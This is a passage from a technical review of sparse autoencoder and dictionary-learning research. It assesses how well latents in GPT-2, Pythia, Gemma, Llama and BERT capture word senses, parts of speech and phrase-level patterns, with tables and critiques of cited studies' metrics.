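| Always the same top latent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Random top latent | about 0 | about 1 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M, layer 4 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

For GPT-2 small, the top latent differs in 38 percent of the different-meaning pairs but in only 6 percent of the same-meaning pairs. A different top latent is therefore a good sign that the meaning has changed, since about 86 percent of the pairs with different top latents are different-meaning pairs. However, the top latent is the same in most different-meaning pairs. In the autoencoders for Pythia and Gemma, the top latent differs almost as often when the meaning stays the same as when it changes, so their accuracy is close to chance.

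Minegishi and colleagues suggest that autoencoder settings need tuning for each model, and that more capable models may have more complex activations. Two larger differences also make the comparison hard to interpret. The Gemma autoencoder comes from a much later layer, and the Pythia autoencoder, judging by its file name, was trained on the output of an attention step instead of the full hidden state.

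For their other experiments, Minegishi and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for GPT-2 small, by default using text from the Word-in-Context dataset. At layer 4, enlarging the dictionary from 6,144 to 49,152 latents raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67, but doubling it again lowered accuracy slightly. Training on general web text raised recall but lowered precision, the share of pairs with the same top latent that also have the same meaning. Removing the sparsity penalty lowered accuracy, precision and recall, which suggests that sparsity helps separate meanings.

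### Activation functions and layers

Minegishi and colleagues also compared three ways of making codes sparse: the standard ReLU with a penalty, TopK, and JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. TopK and JumpReLU were introduced to improve the balance between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. ReLU had the highest F1 score, 0.76 at layer 4, compared with at most 0.67 for JumpReLU and 0.62 to 0.66 for TopK. One caption in the appendix ranks JumpReLU first, but ReLU has the higher printed scores at both layers 4 and 6. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that improving this balance does not necessarily produce latents that separate meanings, and that researchers should also check how well latents do so.

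The advice is sensible, but F1 is a poor basis for the ranking. An autoencoder whose top latent is always the same, whatever the word means, scores 0.67, as high as any of the JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders. The best JumpReLU autoencoder is nearly like this, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50, so its accuracy is at chance.

TopK with 384 active latents had a lower F1, 0.66, but its precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.62 imply an accuracy of about 0.67, well above chance. The ReLU autoencoder at the same layer and dictionary size has a reported accuracy of 0.66, but its F1 and recall imply about 0.72, so those figures probably come from different runs. At layer 6, the accuracy of the same TopK setting drops to about 0.52. These results give some support to ReLU, but they don't reliably rank the three methods.

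Most of these codes are also not very sparse. The ReLU autoencoder averaged 531 active latents for a hidden state of 768 numbers, and JumpReLU averaged between 729 and 831. For comparison, Lawson and colleagues allowed 32. A result about codes with hundreds of active latents might not carry over to the much sparser codes that researchers usually try to read.

The conclusions about where GPT-2 small distinguishes meanings have a similar weakness. Specificity increased from about layer 6 onwards, and within layer 4 it was higher for the attention output than for the other components. Minegishi and colleagues infer that deeper layers and attention help separate the senses. This is plausible because attention brings in information from other words, but specificity also rises whenever the top latents become less consistent, and choosing them at random would score almost 1. They also warn against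 interpreting specificity alone.

The balanced score gives little evidence that depth helps, at least between the two layers for which they report it. With 24,576 latents, accuracy was 0.66 at layer 4 and 0.64 at layer 6, and ReLU's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.81. F1 was lower for the attention output than for the other components, so at least part of the attention output's high specificity may come from giving different top latents to the same meaning. These results don't conflict with Yun and colleagues' finding that BERT separates uses of "left" by layer 4, but they do mean that the sentence-pair test can't confirm the same development across the layers of GPT-2 small.

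### What the largest activation leaves out

The top latent can be the same in both sentences even when the codes separate the senses perfectly. Suppose the code for "space" near the astronauts has an activation of 10 on a latent for the word "space" and 4 on a latent for space travel, while the code for "space" near the teeth has 10 on the same word latent and 4 on a latent for gaps. The smaller activations identify the meaning, but the test counts the pair as a failure because the word latent has the largest activation both times.

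Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may reflect something unrelated to meaning, and propose measures based on the complete code for future work. They made one comparison of complete codes themselves. When a word had different meanings in two contexts, the cosine distance between its sparse codes was larger than the distance between the original hidden states. They take this to mean that the autoencoder disentangles the meanings. But they report the distances only for different-meaning pairs, and an autoencoder with 98,304 latents might push any two contexts apart. To demonstrate disentangling, they would need to show that the distance grows more when the meaning changes than when only the sentence does.

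They also checked what the top latents stand for by using the logit lens to compute which vocabulary tokens each latent's decoder direction promotes. The results for "space" look convincing. The latent for the astronaut sentence promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the latent for the teeth sentence promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

The other two examples are much weaker. For "ball" meaning a dance, the favoured tokens include "oons", "istics" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with a social gathering, but all three tokens are continuations of the letters "ball", as in "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". For "save", they interpret "Cache" as a sign of saving computer data, but the sentence is about a woman keeping family photographs in a drawer. Both pairs count as successes because the top latents differ between the sentences, even though the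 favoured tokens do not describe the intended meaning.

The post *Tokenized SAEs* offers a likely reason why word latents dominate. Single tokens and short token sequences recur constantly in training data, while any wider context is rare, so an autoencoder can greatly reduce its error by learning latents that mostly reconstruct the current token. The post proposes adding a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The table supplies what all uses of "space" have in common, so the latents can represent how each use differs. In tests on GPT-2 small and Pythia 1.4B, this improved the balance between sparsity and accuracy for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. In GPT-2 small, the autoencoders generally reached the same quality about eight times as fast.

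Neuronpedia, a website with pages for individual latents, gives two automatic descriptions of a latent near the start of GPT-2 small, from the same collection of autoencoders that Minegishi and colleagues tested. One is "occurrences of the definite article". The other, by a different language model, is "the" followed by certain other words. Since GPT-2 has no access to later words when it processes "the", the latent can at most respond to earlier text that makes those words likely.

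A lookup table for tokens would also make the sentence-pair test more informative. In 62 percent of GPT-2 small's different-meaning pairs, the top latent is the same in both sentences. If this happens because the latent represents the word regardless of its sense, adding the table should raise specificity with little loss of recall. If neither score changes, the autoencoder probably doesn't clearly distinguish the senses in those pairs.

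Present evidence supports the weaker form of the old claim, that sparse codes contain information that separates many word senses. Berend's results indicate this for contextual vectors, and the top latents indicate it less completely for GPT-2 small. The stronger claim, that each sense has its own atom, has support only in selected cases. Even factor 30, the most carefully tested of these, covers several senses of "leave", and in larger dictionaries a single sense can have many latents.

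## Parts of speech and inflection

Parts of speech are easier to test than word senses. People disagree about how many meanings "guarantee" has, but Universal Dependencies, a project that publishes treebanks with common labels for many languages, uses only 17 parts of speech. Its annotators have assigned one to every word in the treebanks, so a researcher can compare an atom with labels on hundreds of thousands of words.

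As with word senses, the claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a word's complete code predicts its part of speech. The strong form is that a single atom represents a part of speech, so that one atom is active on nearly all nouns, for example, and on little else. The weak form can be true without the strong one. If one atom is active on animals, another on tools and a third on diseases, a classifier can label a word a noun whenever any of the three is active, even though none of them represents nouns as a whole.

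### Noun phrases and intruding words

Faruqui and colleagues did not test part-of-speech tagging. Their closest task was to decide how the words in a three-word noun phrase group together. For example, "phone" belongs with "company" in "local phone company", but "blood" belongs with "pressure" in "blood pressure medicine". A classifier took the three words' vectors, joined end to end, and predicted the Penn Treebank's grouping. On 2,227 such phrases, sparse codes raised accuracy from 77.9 to 82.3 percent for GloVe vectors and from 80.1 to 81.6 percent for word2vec. Two other kinds of vectors gained just under 2 points each.

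Sparse codes also helped classify questions by type, newsgroup posts by topic and film reviews by sentiment. The average gain across all tasks and vectors was 4.2 points. A version with no negative coefficients and every nonzero coefficient replaced with 1 did slightly better on average, so most of the useful information is evidently in which atoms are active.

The grouping task is a weak test of part-of-speech information, since all three words can be nouns under either grouping. It depends more on which words commonly go together. The sparse codes were also ten times as long as the GloVe vectors, so the classifier had 9,000 inputs instead of 900. Sparsity alone does not explain the gain, because two methods that simplified the original vectors without lengthening them lowered the average score.

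Faruqui and colleagues also tested whether people could see what the words on one coordinate have in common. Judges had to pick the intruder from a set of five words. Four of the words ranked at the top of one coordinate, while the intruder ranked in the bottom half of that coordinate but high on another. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Three judges found the intruder 57 percent of the time with the original vectors and 71 percent with the sparse codes, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The paper's text describes this as a rise in agreement between judges, but its table lists these figures as accuracy and shows agreement rising from 70 to 77 percent.

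A correct answer does not show what the other four words have in common. "Identity" differs from them in subject, but it is also a noun among words that can all be adjectives, so a judge could have picked it for either reason. In most of the other groups printed for the sparse codes, the words share a subject, as "fracture", "breathing", "wound" and "tissue" do.

### Tagging from sparse codes

Berend (2016), in *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling*, tested the weak claim directly. He used 1,024 atoms to code word vectors of 64 numbers, trained on Wikipedia. For each word, his tagger received a list of the active atoms and their signs, but not the sizes of their coefficients, along with the same lists for the words immediately before and after. It chose the tags for the whole sentence together, without access to spelling, capital letters or the words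 themselves.

Berend compared this tagger with two others, one based on word forms and one that also used prefixes, suffixes and other details of spelling. The table gives average accuracy in percent over treebanks in 12 languages, with 12 parts of speech:

| Input to the tagger | 150 training sentences | 1,500 training sentences | All training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse codes | 84.83 | 91.90 | 94.44 |
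| Word forms | 70.28 | 85.05 | 90.77 |
| Word forms and spelling | 81.07 | 91.82 | 95.75 |

The codes help most when labelled text is scarce. A tagger that uses only word forms learns nothing about "telephone" unless the word occurs in the training sentences. With sparse codes, it can tag "telephone" as a noun because the word shares atoms with nouns that did occur. This requires a vector for the word. For two Ancient Greek treebanks, Berend had to use vectors trained on Modern Greek, which covered fewer than half of the words, and the codes did much worse than word forms.

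The original dense vectors contain the same information from Wikipedia, but they averaged 91.17 percent with all the training data. The gap was larger with GloVe vectors, at 81.53 percent for the dense version and 91.92 percent for the sparse one. Part of the difference may come from the format, because a simple tagger can do more with a thousand yes-or-no inputs per word than with 64 numbers. Berend also tried Brown clustering, an older method that puts each word into exactly one group, and it reached 93.27 percent with 1,024 groups learned from the same text. These ordinary groups of similar words came within about 1.2 points of the atoms, which makes it less likely that the atoms' success depends on any of them representing a grammatical class.

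Berend also varied the window of neighbouring words used to train the vectors. Two words on each side gave better tagging than ten. Close neighbours depend heavily on grammar (nouns often follow "the", for example), while distant ones depend more on the topic. Discourse atoms may therefore reflect little grammar partly because of how researchers trained the underlying vectors.

### Factors for grammatical forms

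Zhang and colleagues found some atoms that closely match an inflection. The top words on their superlative atom, about 70 in all, include "strongest", "funniest" and "largest", as well as "worst" and "most", which do not end in "-est". GloVe treats every word as an indivisible unit, so the atom must come from how people use superlatives. fastText builds word vectors partly from short letter sequences, so spelling can mislead it. Its vector for "sing" has an abnormally large coefficient on a present-tense atom because the word ends in "ing".

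Other forms had several factors each. Zhang and colleagues measured how often factors were active on the same words and clustered the ones that often occurred together. One cluster covers the past tense and another the singular. In that dictionary, these inflections match groups of factors better than single factors.

They also edited word vectors with the factors. Adding four times the superlative factor to "good" gave a vector whose nearest word was "best", and subtracting four times a profession factor from "dancers" gave "dance". These are selected examples, and the paper reports no success rate.

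Zhang and colleagues' larger test used analogies such as "slow is to slower as good is to better". The usual method computes "slower" minus "slow" plus "good" and picks the nearest word. It often finds the right word in the wrong form, such as "cheapest" instead of "cheaper" or "enhance" instead of "enhanced". They added a filter that requires a candidate to have larger coefficients on the relevant group of factors than the words in the opposite category of the same task. For grammatical analogies, this raised accuracy from 72.6 to 79.8 percent with GloVe, from 68.0 to 73.5 percent with one version of word2vec, and from 89.4 to 91.2 percent with fastText. Accuracy fell in only three of the 56 combinations of task and vectors.

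These gains suggest that the factors separate grammatical forms across many words. But the comparison favours the filter, which uses other words from the same task, while the usual method uses only the three words in the question.

The coefficient of a noun atom cannot by itself show whether a word is a noun, because it depends on the other atoms in the sum. In *Word Equations*, where coefficients can be negative, the sum for the noun "carbon" begins with 0.79 times "nitrogen" and includes −0.21 times the atom for nouns and 0.16 times the atom for adjectives. "Nitrogen" is also a noun, and its vector probably supplies most of what nouns have in common, so the noun atom only corrects the remainder.

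### A word's typical class

All of these results concern how a word form typically behaves. "Drink" has the same static vector, and so the same code, in "to drink" and "the drink". That code may contain atoms typical of both nouns and verbs, but it cannot show whether the word is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, a limit that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

The highest accuracy that a classifier can reach from the word form alone is

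$$\sum_w p(w)\,\max_c\, p(c\mid w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of the text made up of word $w$ and $p(c\mid w)$ is the share of its occurrences that have class $c$. If "drink" is a verb 70 percent of the time, the best possible classifier always calls it a verb and is wrong in the other 30 percent. The limit for a whole text can still be high, because many words nearly always belong to the same class. Berend's tagger can exceed it only because it also uses the codes of neighbouring words.

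This limit affects inflection less than part of speech, because inflection usually changes the word form. "Largest", for example, is a superlative in any sentence. The limit still applies when two inflections share a form, as with "cut", which can be present or past tense.

Hidden states do not have this limit, as BERT's factor for the verb "left" showed. But a single word is a narrow test, because a factor could activate on "left" as a verb without activating on verbs in general.

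### All 17 classes in Llama 3 8B

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested every part of speech in running text. They took hidden states from layer 30 of Meta's Llama-3-8B, close to the model's output, and encoded them with a public sparse autoencoder that has 131,072 latents. The text came from GUM, an English treebank of 252,284 tokens from genres such as news, academic writing, blogs and legal text. When the tokenizer split a word, they used the hidden state at its first piece.

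That choice and the model's design limit what the latents can show. Llama's hidden state at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so the state at "that" is the same in "I know that man" and "I know that he left". The word is a determiner in the first sentence and a conjunction in the second, but no latent at that position can distinguish the two uses.

For each class, Bondielli and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish its tokens from all others, using a penalty that sets most of the classifier's weights to zero. The classifiers did well for most classes, which supports the weak claim. They then ranked the latents with positive weights from largest weight to smallest and treated them as candidates for representing each class.

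To measure how many of these latents a class needs, they defined the coverage of the first $k$ latents on the list for class $c$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k)=\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,\ell\in L_c^{(k)}: a_\ell(t)>0\big]$$

Here $T_c$ is the set of tokens with class $c$, $L_c^{(k)}$ is the set of the first $k$ latents, and $a_\ell(t)$ is the activation of latent $\ell$ on token $t$. The bracket is 1 if at least one latent in the set is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first latent for nouns is active on 60 of 100 nouns, the second adds 20 nouns that the first missed, and the third adds 15 more. Coverage rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and then to 0.95. Bondielli and colleagues stopped adding latents at a coverage of 0.95, so the group for nouns would have three latents.

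The 17 groups together contain 498 different latents, or about 0.4 percent of the dictionary, and 12 percent of the 498 belong to more than one group. A single classifier that used only these latents to choose among all the classes did about as well as one that used the full code. The group sizes below follow from percentages in the paper's appendix:

| Part of speech | Latents in its group | Distinctiveness |
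|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.26 |
| Punctuation | 7 | 0.33 |
| Determiner | 11 | 0.35 |
| Preposition (adposition) | 16 | 0.35 |
| Pronoun | 20 | 0.23 |
| Noun | 34 | 0.34 |
| Interjection | 38 | 0.09 |
| Verb | 52 | 0.30 |
| Proper noun | 60 | 0.27 |
| Adverb | 72 | 0.22 |
| Adjective | 81 | 0.31 |

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage counts the tokens a group catches and ignores false alarms. A latent active on every token in the corpus would cover every noun by itself. To check for this, Bondielli and colleagues computed $M_{c,c'}$, the share of class $c$ tokens on which at least one latent from the group for class $c'$ is active. They used it to define distinctiveness:

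$$D(c)=\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'}M_{c,c'}}$$

The score is 1 if tokens of a class activate only their own group, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if they activate all the groups equally often. On the test portion of GUM, which was not used to choose the latents, the average score was 0.27. For most classes, at least one latent from the right group was active on about 95 percent of tokens or more, so the groups carried over to new text.

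The sum in the denominator is the average number of groups that a token of class $c$ activates. For nouns, $M_{c,c}$ is 0.949 and distinctiveness is 0.336, which gives an average of about 2.8 groups, nearly two of them for other classes. Adverbs activate about 4.4 groups and interjections about ten. The groups are far from random, but an active latent from the noun group is weak evidence that a token is a noun.

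Short test sentences gave a similar result. Bondielli and colleagues put 160 nouns and 20 verbs into templates such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk", sometimes adding an adjective, an adverb or punctuation. On average, the groups detected 94 percent of the true classes, but only 19 percent of the classes they indicated were correct. Some of the errors came from latents that respond to the first token of a text. When "1." preceded the sentence, these latents activated on the number instead of on "I". Adding "loyal" to "There is a dog" activated more of the adjective latents, but some were already active without an adjective.

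Closed classes, such as determiners and conjunctions, have a small, fixed set of words, while open classes, such as nouns and verbs, keep gaining new ones. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that group size mostly reflects how many different words a class has. A few latents for "the", "a" and "this" could cover most determiners without representing determiners as a class. Bricken and colleagues had found separate latents for "the" in different kinds of text, so other models do have latents tied to a single determiner.

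The figures fit this explanation only in part. Closed classes do have smaller groups at layer 30, but nouns, which have a huge vocabulary, need fewer latents than adverbs or interjections. The order also changes with depth. In an appendix, Bondielli and colleagues repeated the analysis at layers 2 and 15. Nouns needed 12 latents at layer 2 and 34 at layer 30, while prepositions went from 71 to 16. Lexical variety cannot explain this change, because the vocabulary is the same at every layer. Layer 2 may have a few latents active on a wide range of words, including most nouns, which would fit the low average distinctiveness at that layer (0.15).

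The sizes also depend on the ranking method, which orders latents by their weight in a classifier rather than by how many tokens they cover. A different selection might therefore reach 95 percent with fewer latents.

### The tie with the input embeddings

Bondielli and colleagues compared the latents with the raw hidden states and with Llama's input embeddings, the token vectors before the first layer. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across all classes, so a rare class counts as much as nouns do.

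| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hidden states at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Input embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Latents, with a random class for each word form | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Input embeddings are static vectors, so a classifier that uses them can only learn each token's typical class, which is enough for an accuracy of 0.88. A classifier that uses the hidden states at layer 30 reaches 0.92, cutting the error rate by a third, presumably because the hidden states include context. A classifier that uses the latents is no more accurate than the one that uses the embeddings.

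The tie might mean that the latents represent mainly the word and its typical class, or that they contain some information from context but have lost as much other information in the encoding. The comparison also puts 498 latents against vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a tie could count as efficient compression. Accuracy on words that change class, such as "drink" and "left", would help decide between the two explanations, because predictions from the embeddings must be the same every time such a word appears. Bondielli and colleagues do not report this accuracy, but they note that latents for verbs are also active on nouns with the same spelling, as in "the drink", which suggests that at least some of these latents follow the word form.

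The last row of the table reports a test of whether the classifier had only memorised the class of each word. Bondielli and colleagues gave each word form a random class and trained the classifier again. If it had been memorising, it should have learned the random classes just as well, but accuracy dropped from 0.88 to 0.54. They conclude that word identity has a minor role. One sentence in the paper gives the macro-F1 for the real classes as 0.97, but the table gives 0.78, which fits the gap of 34 to 37 points that they describe.

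This conclusion goes too far. The test rules out pure word-by-word memorisation, but a classifier doesn't need to memorise words to predict typical classes. Nouns have vectors similar to those of other nouns, so the classifier can learn a rule that covers many words, even from static vectors. Random classes break that pattern, so a large drop would be expected even if the latents contained no information from the sentence.

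In another control, they replaced some or all of the 498 latents with randomly chosen ones. Accuracy fell to 0.69 with half replaced and to about 0.24 with all replaced. Random latents are an easy baseline to beat because most latents in such a large dictionary are probably active on very few tokens. Random latents that were active as often as the originals would have been a stricter comparison.

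The study covers one model and one autoencoder. Bondielli and colleagues also list the choice of layer as a limitation, although the appendix reduces that concern. It reports similar results for layers 2 and 15, where the groups contained 530 and 501 latents in total and accuracy was 0.87 and 0.88. The particular latents are less likely to generalise. Paulo and Belrose found instability in similarly large autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, so another training run might divide the classes among different latents.

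### Latents active on a large share of tokens

A single latent for all nouns would conflict with the idea of a sparse code. About 17 percent of the tokens in the training portion of GUM are nouns, so the latent would be active on about one token in six. In an autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents, it would also be one of those latents on every noun, when latents for particular words or subjects may reduce the error more. Coordinating conjunctions make up only 3 percent of the tokens, so a latent for them would be much less unusual.

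Some latents are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these "dense" latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Other researchers had suspected that they were faults of training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the hidden states of one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and a new autoencoder trained on what remained learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect, so the dense ones seem to reflect something in the hidden states.

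To test whether dense latents track word classes, they ran about 200,000 tokens of the Brown corpus through the model and measured how well a token's class predicts whether a latent is active. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When class membership and latent activity are both yes-or-no, the AUC is the average of the share of tokens activating the latent that belong to the class and the share of tokens not activating it that fall outside the class.

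Most individual parts of speech, such as verbs, predicted the latents poorly. When Sun and colleagues combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category of "meaningful words", it scored about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers. These results support a broad distinction between content words and function words, such as "the" and "in", more than they support distinctions among traditional parts of speech.

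Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Activations cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. In layer 2, one latent of such a pair is active on content words and the other on function words and proper nouns. The pair fits the category only loosely, because the score counts proper nouns as meaningful words. The early layer is another reason for caution, since the token alone is enough to distinguish "the" from "telephone".

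Dense latents may also help explain the atoms that earlier studies could not interpret. Zhang and colleagues were unable to name up to a tenth of their factors, and some of those were weakly active on more than 10 percent of the vocabulary. Arora and colleagues discarded the atoms that appeared in the codes of the most words. Some of these atoms could have tracked broad grammatical distinctions, although Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents even in a modern model.

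### Candidates for a single latent

The best candidates for a part of speech captured by a single latent come from the same two studies. Sun and colleagues show a latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that activates selectively on proper nouns, but they illustrate it with sample text and give no precision or recall. Bondielli and colleagues found that a single latent had by far the largest weight in each of the classifiers for determiners, coordinating conjunctions, pronouns, punctuation and verbs, but found no such latent for adjectives, adverbs or proper nouns.

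The verb latent is the most interesting of these because verbs are too varied for it to be mainly a detector for one word, as a determiner latent could be for "the". But a latent can have a large weight without being active on most verbs, because the weight also depends on how strong its activations are. The test that Yun and colleagues applied to "left" would settle whether the verb latent is active on most verbs if someone extended it to all of them. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) runs a similar test, using F1 to score single latents against parts of speech, but in a formal language instead of natural text.

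Automatic descriptions are a poor substitute for such a test. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists a latent described as responding to Russian endings for case, number, gender and tense, along with several other kinds of ending. Even if the description is accurate, the latent combines categories that are separate in Russian grammar. The example tokens cast doubt on the description, since they include "Александ" and "ров", which look like pieces of the surname Aleksandrov. A second latent, whose description adds prepositions and conjunctions, has the same list of example tokens.

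Precision and recall would not show whether the model uses the latent. Bondielli and colleagues did not change any activations, and they warn that their classifier weights are not causal evidence. Inflection is convenient for testing whether a model uses a latent, because it affects which words can follow. For example, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) judges latents by their effect on whether the model produces a singular or a plural verb.

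## Phrase and clause patterns

Yun and colleagues labeled some of their mid-level factors with grammatical categories, such as "consecutive adjectives", "past tense" and "attributive clauses". Other labels describe habits of Wikipedia's writers, such as giving a metric conversion in parentheses after a measurement. None of the labels concerns subject-verb agreement, which several later studies of GPT-style models examined.

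### Ten factors and their top 200 examples

For ten mid-level factors, Yun and colleagues took the 200 hidden states with the largest coefficients at each of four layers and recorded what percentage matched the label:

| Factor | Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Unit conversion in parentheses | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| 42 | Something unfortunate happened | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
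| 50 | Doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 86 | Consecutive years naming a sports season | 0 | 100 | 85 | 95.5 |
| 102 | African names | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 125 | A person's profession and name, with a paraphrase | 15.5 | 99 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 184 | Institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39 | 63 |
| 193 | Time span in years | 97 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| 195 | List of nouns | 8 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
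| 225 | Place in the US, as "city, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91 | 77.5 |

These percentages measure precision among the strongest activations, not recall. The labels came from reading top examples, so the high scores in the later layers are less surprising. The low scores at layer 4 are more informative, because they show that a label such as "list of nouns" is not so broad that it fits any text.

Some of the 200 examples probably repeat each other. The appendix prints 15 examples for factor 50, but they come from only ten passages because overlapping stretches of the same article count as separate examples. Six of the 15 examples for factor 102 contain the name Mwanga.

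Few of the ten patterns are grammatical. The list of nouns is defined by part of speech, and factor 125 fits a construction in which a profession comes directly before a name, as in "cricket historian derek birley notes". "Something unfortunate happened" is defined by meaning, and its examples range from a broken foot to a typhus outbreak. African names can be identified without a phrase, which may be why that factor scores 99 percent as early as layer 4.

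Yun and colleagues see the unit conversion factor as gradually assembled from parts. At layers 4 and 6, its top examples already contain parentheses, but these hold journal issue numbers or the names of actors and their roles. By layer 10, nearly all the top examples are conversions. The one clear exception among the 15 printed is "lynette federer (born durand)", which gives a second name for a person instead of a second measure of a length. The factor may therefore cover restatements in parentheses generally, with conversions as the most common kind.

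But not all the scores rise with depth. The score for time spans hardly changes, and the score for places in the US falls from 91.5 percent at layer 6 to 77.5 percent at layer 10.

Several of these patterns would look different in a GPT-style model, which can detect a list only after several items, whereas BERT can detect one at the first noun. The studies of agreement and tense in GPT-style models did not look for latents for lists or unit conversions, so they are not evidence for or against these factors.

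### Consecutive adjectives or the language of reviews?

Yun and colleagues tested one mid-level label more directly. Factor 35, "consecutive adjectives", had a coefficient of 9.5 at layer 8 on a quotation about an album. They altered the quotation in several ways, added two other texts and computed the coefficient again:

| Text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original: "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs" | 9.5 |
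| Other positive adjectives, such as "delightful" and "lively" | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives, such as "annoying" and "boring" | 8.2 |
| New sentence calling a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| Three adjectives deleted, leaving "thrilling and sometimes downright silly songs" | 7.8 |
| Neutral words: "natural, smooth, rock, electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three of the first four adjectives masked | 5.3 |
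| Unrelated quotation about balloons in a battle | 0.0 |

They conclude that the coefficient rises as a text gets closer to the pattern, but whether it does depends on what the pattern is. If the factor measured the length of a run of adjectives, the version with four neutral words in a row should score higher than the one with only "thrilling" and "silly", but it scores 6.2 against 7.8. "Rock" is a doubtful adjective, which may explain some of the difference, but the words' meaning evidently matters as well as their grammatical class. The factor seems to respond to evaluative adjectives, favourable or not, since the negative ones still give 8.2.

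The masked version keeps the same two adjectives as the shortened one, but its coefficient is 2.5 lower. The markers for unknown words must therefore disturb the factor in a way that deleting the words does not. This is also a problem for the saliency maps, which rely on the same markers.

The test includes no run of adjectives outside a review, such as "a small, grey, long-tailed animal". That kind of phrase would best show whether the factor responds to syntax or to reviews. Every text with a high coefficient describes an album or a book, and the text with a coefficient of zero contains neither a review nor a run of adjectives. Most of the printed top examples also quote critics, so "a string of judgements in a review" fits the evidence at least as well as "consecutive adjectives".

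### "Past tense" and "attributive clauses"

The labels that sound most like grammar have less support. For factor 99, "past tense", and factor 25, "attributive clauses", the paper contains only 15 top examples each from layer 10, with no constructed sentences or percentages.

All 15 passages for factor 99 contain a past-tense verb, but the range of verbs is narrow. Six passages use "ranked", three use "released", and the rest use "rated", "described", "noted", "listed", "considered" and "began releasing". The subject is always a critic, a publication, a company or a ratings body, and the verb is usually followed by the thing judged or published. Nine of the passages are about songs or albums.

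Wikipedia describes most events in the past tense, so 15 past-tense verbs are weak evidence that the factor responds to tense. The label "a critic or publisher ranks or releases a work" fits the list just as well and is much narrower. Testing the factor on the Brown corpus, which tags past-tense verbs of every kind, could show which label is right. If the factor is inactive on "walked" and "died", it isn't an example of an atom that helps to rebuild thousands of different verbs.

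An attributive clause, more often called a relative clause, describes a noun, as in "argentina, which ranks 17th". Ten of the 15 examples for factor 25 contain one, introduced by "which", "who" or "that". In one of the five that don't, a figure for women's median income follows another figure, and in another, a song's chart positions in several countries follow its position in America.

In all 15 examples, a later item parallels an earlier one. "And" introduces the later item in 13 of them, and "or" and "while" do so in the other two. One example mentions an exit "which serves the quonset freeway" and then "exit 7a, which serves route 402". The label "the second of two parallel descriptions" therefore fits all 15 examples, while Yun and colleagues' label fits two thirds of them. Factor 25 may still be syntactic, but it seems to follow coordination more closely than relative clauses.

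### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". Making the subject plural therefore changes which verb form is correct, and a GPT-style model's probabilities show which form it favours. Yun and colleagues reported no factor for agreement, so success on agreement would support dictionary learning in general but would not confirm any factor they reported in BERT.

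Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied it in the six-layer Pythia-70M. They trained autoencoders on each layer's hidden states and on the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts, with 32,768 latents per autoencoder. Their sentences had four structures:

| Structure | Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
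| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

To find the latents that matter, they compared pairs of inputs that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". With $m$ as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", the indirect effect of a latent with activation $a$ is

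$$\mathrm{IE}=m\big(x_{\text{teacher}}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=a_{\text{teachers}})\big)-m(x_{\text{teacher}})$$

The "do" means that the experimenter sets this one activation to its value in the other input and runs the rest of the model as usual. If the difference is large, the latent strongly influences the verb.

Running the model separately for each of more than half a million latents would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated each effect as a slope times a change, $\nabla_a m\,(a_{\text{teachers}}-a_{\text{teacher}})$. For example, if a latent has an activation of 0 on "teacher" and 4 on "teachers", and $m$ rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 2. A single slope gave poor estimates in the earliest layers, so they used the slopes at ten points between the two values.

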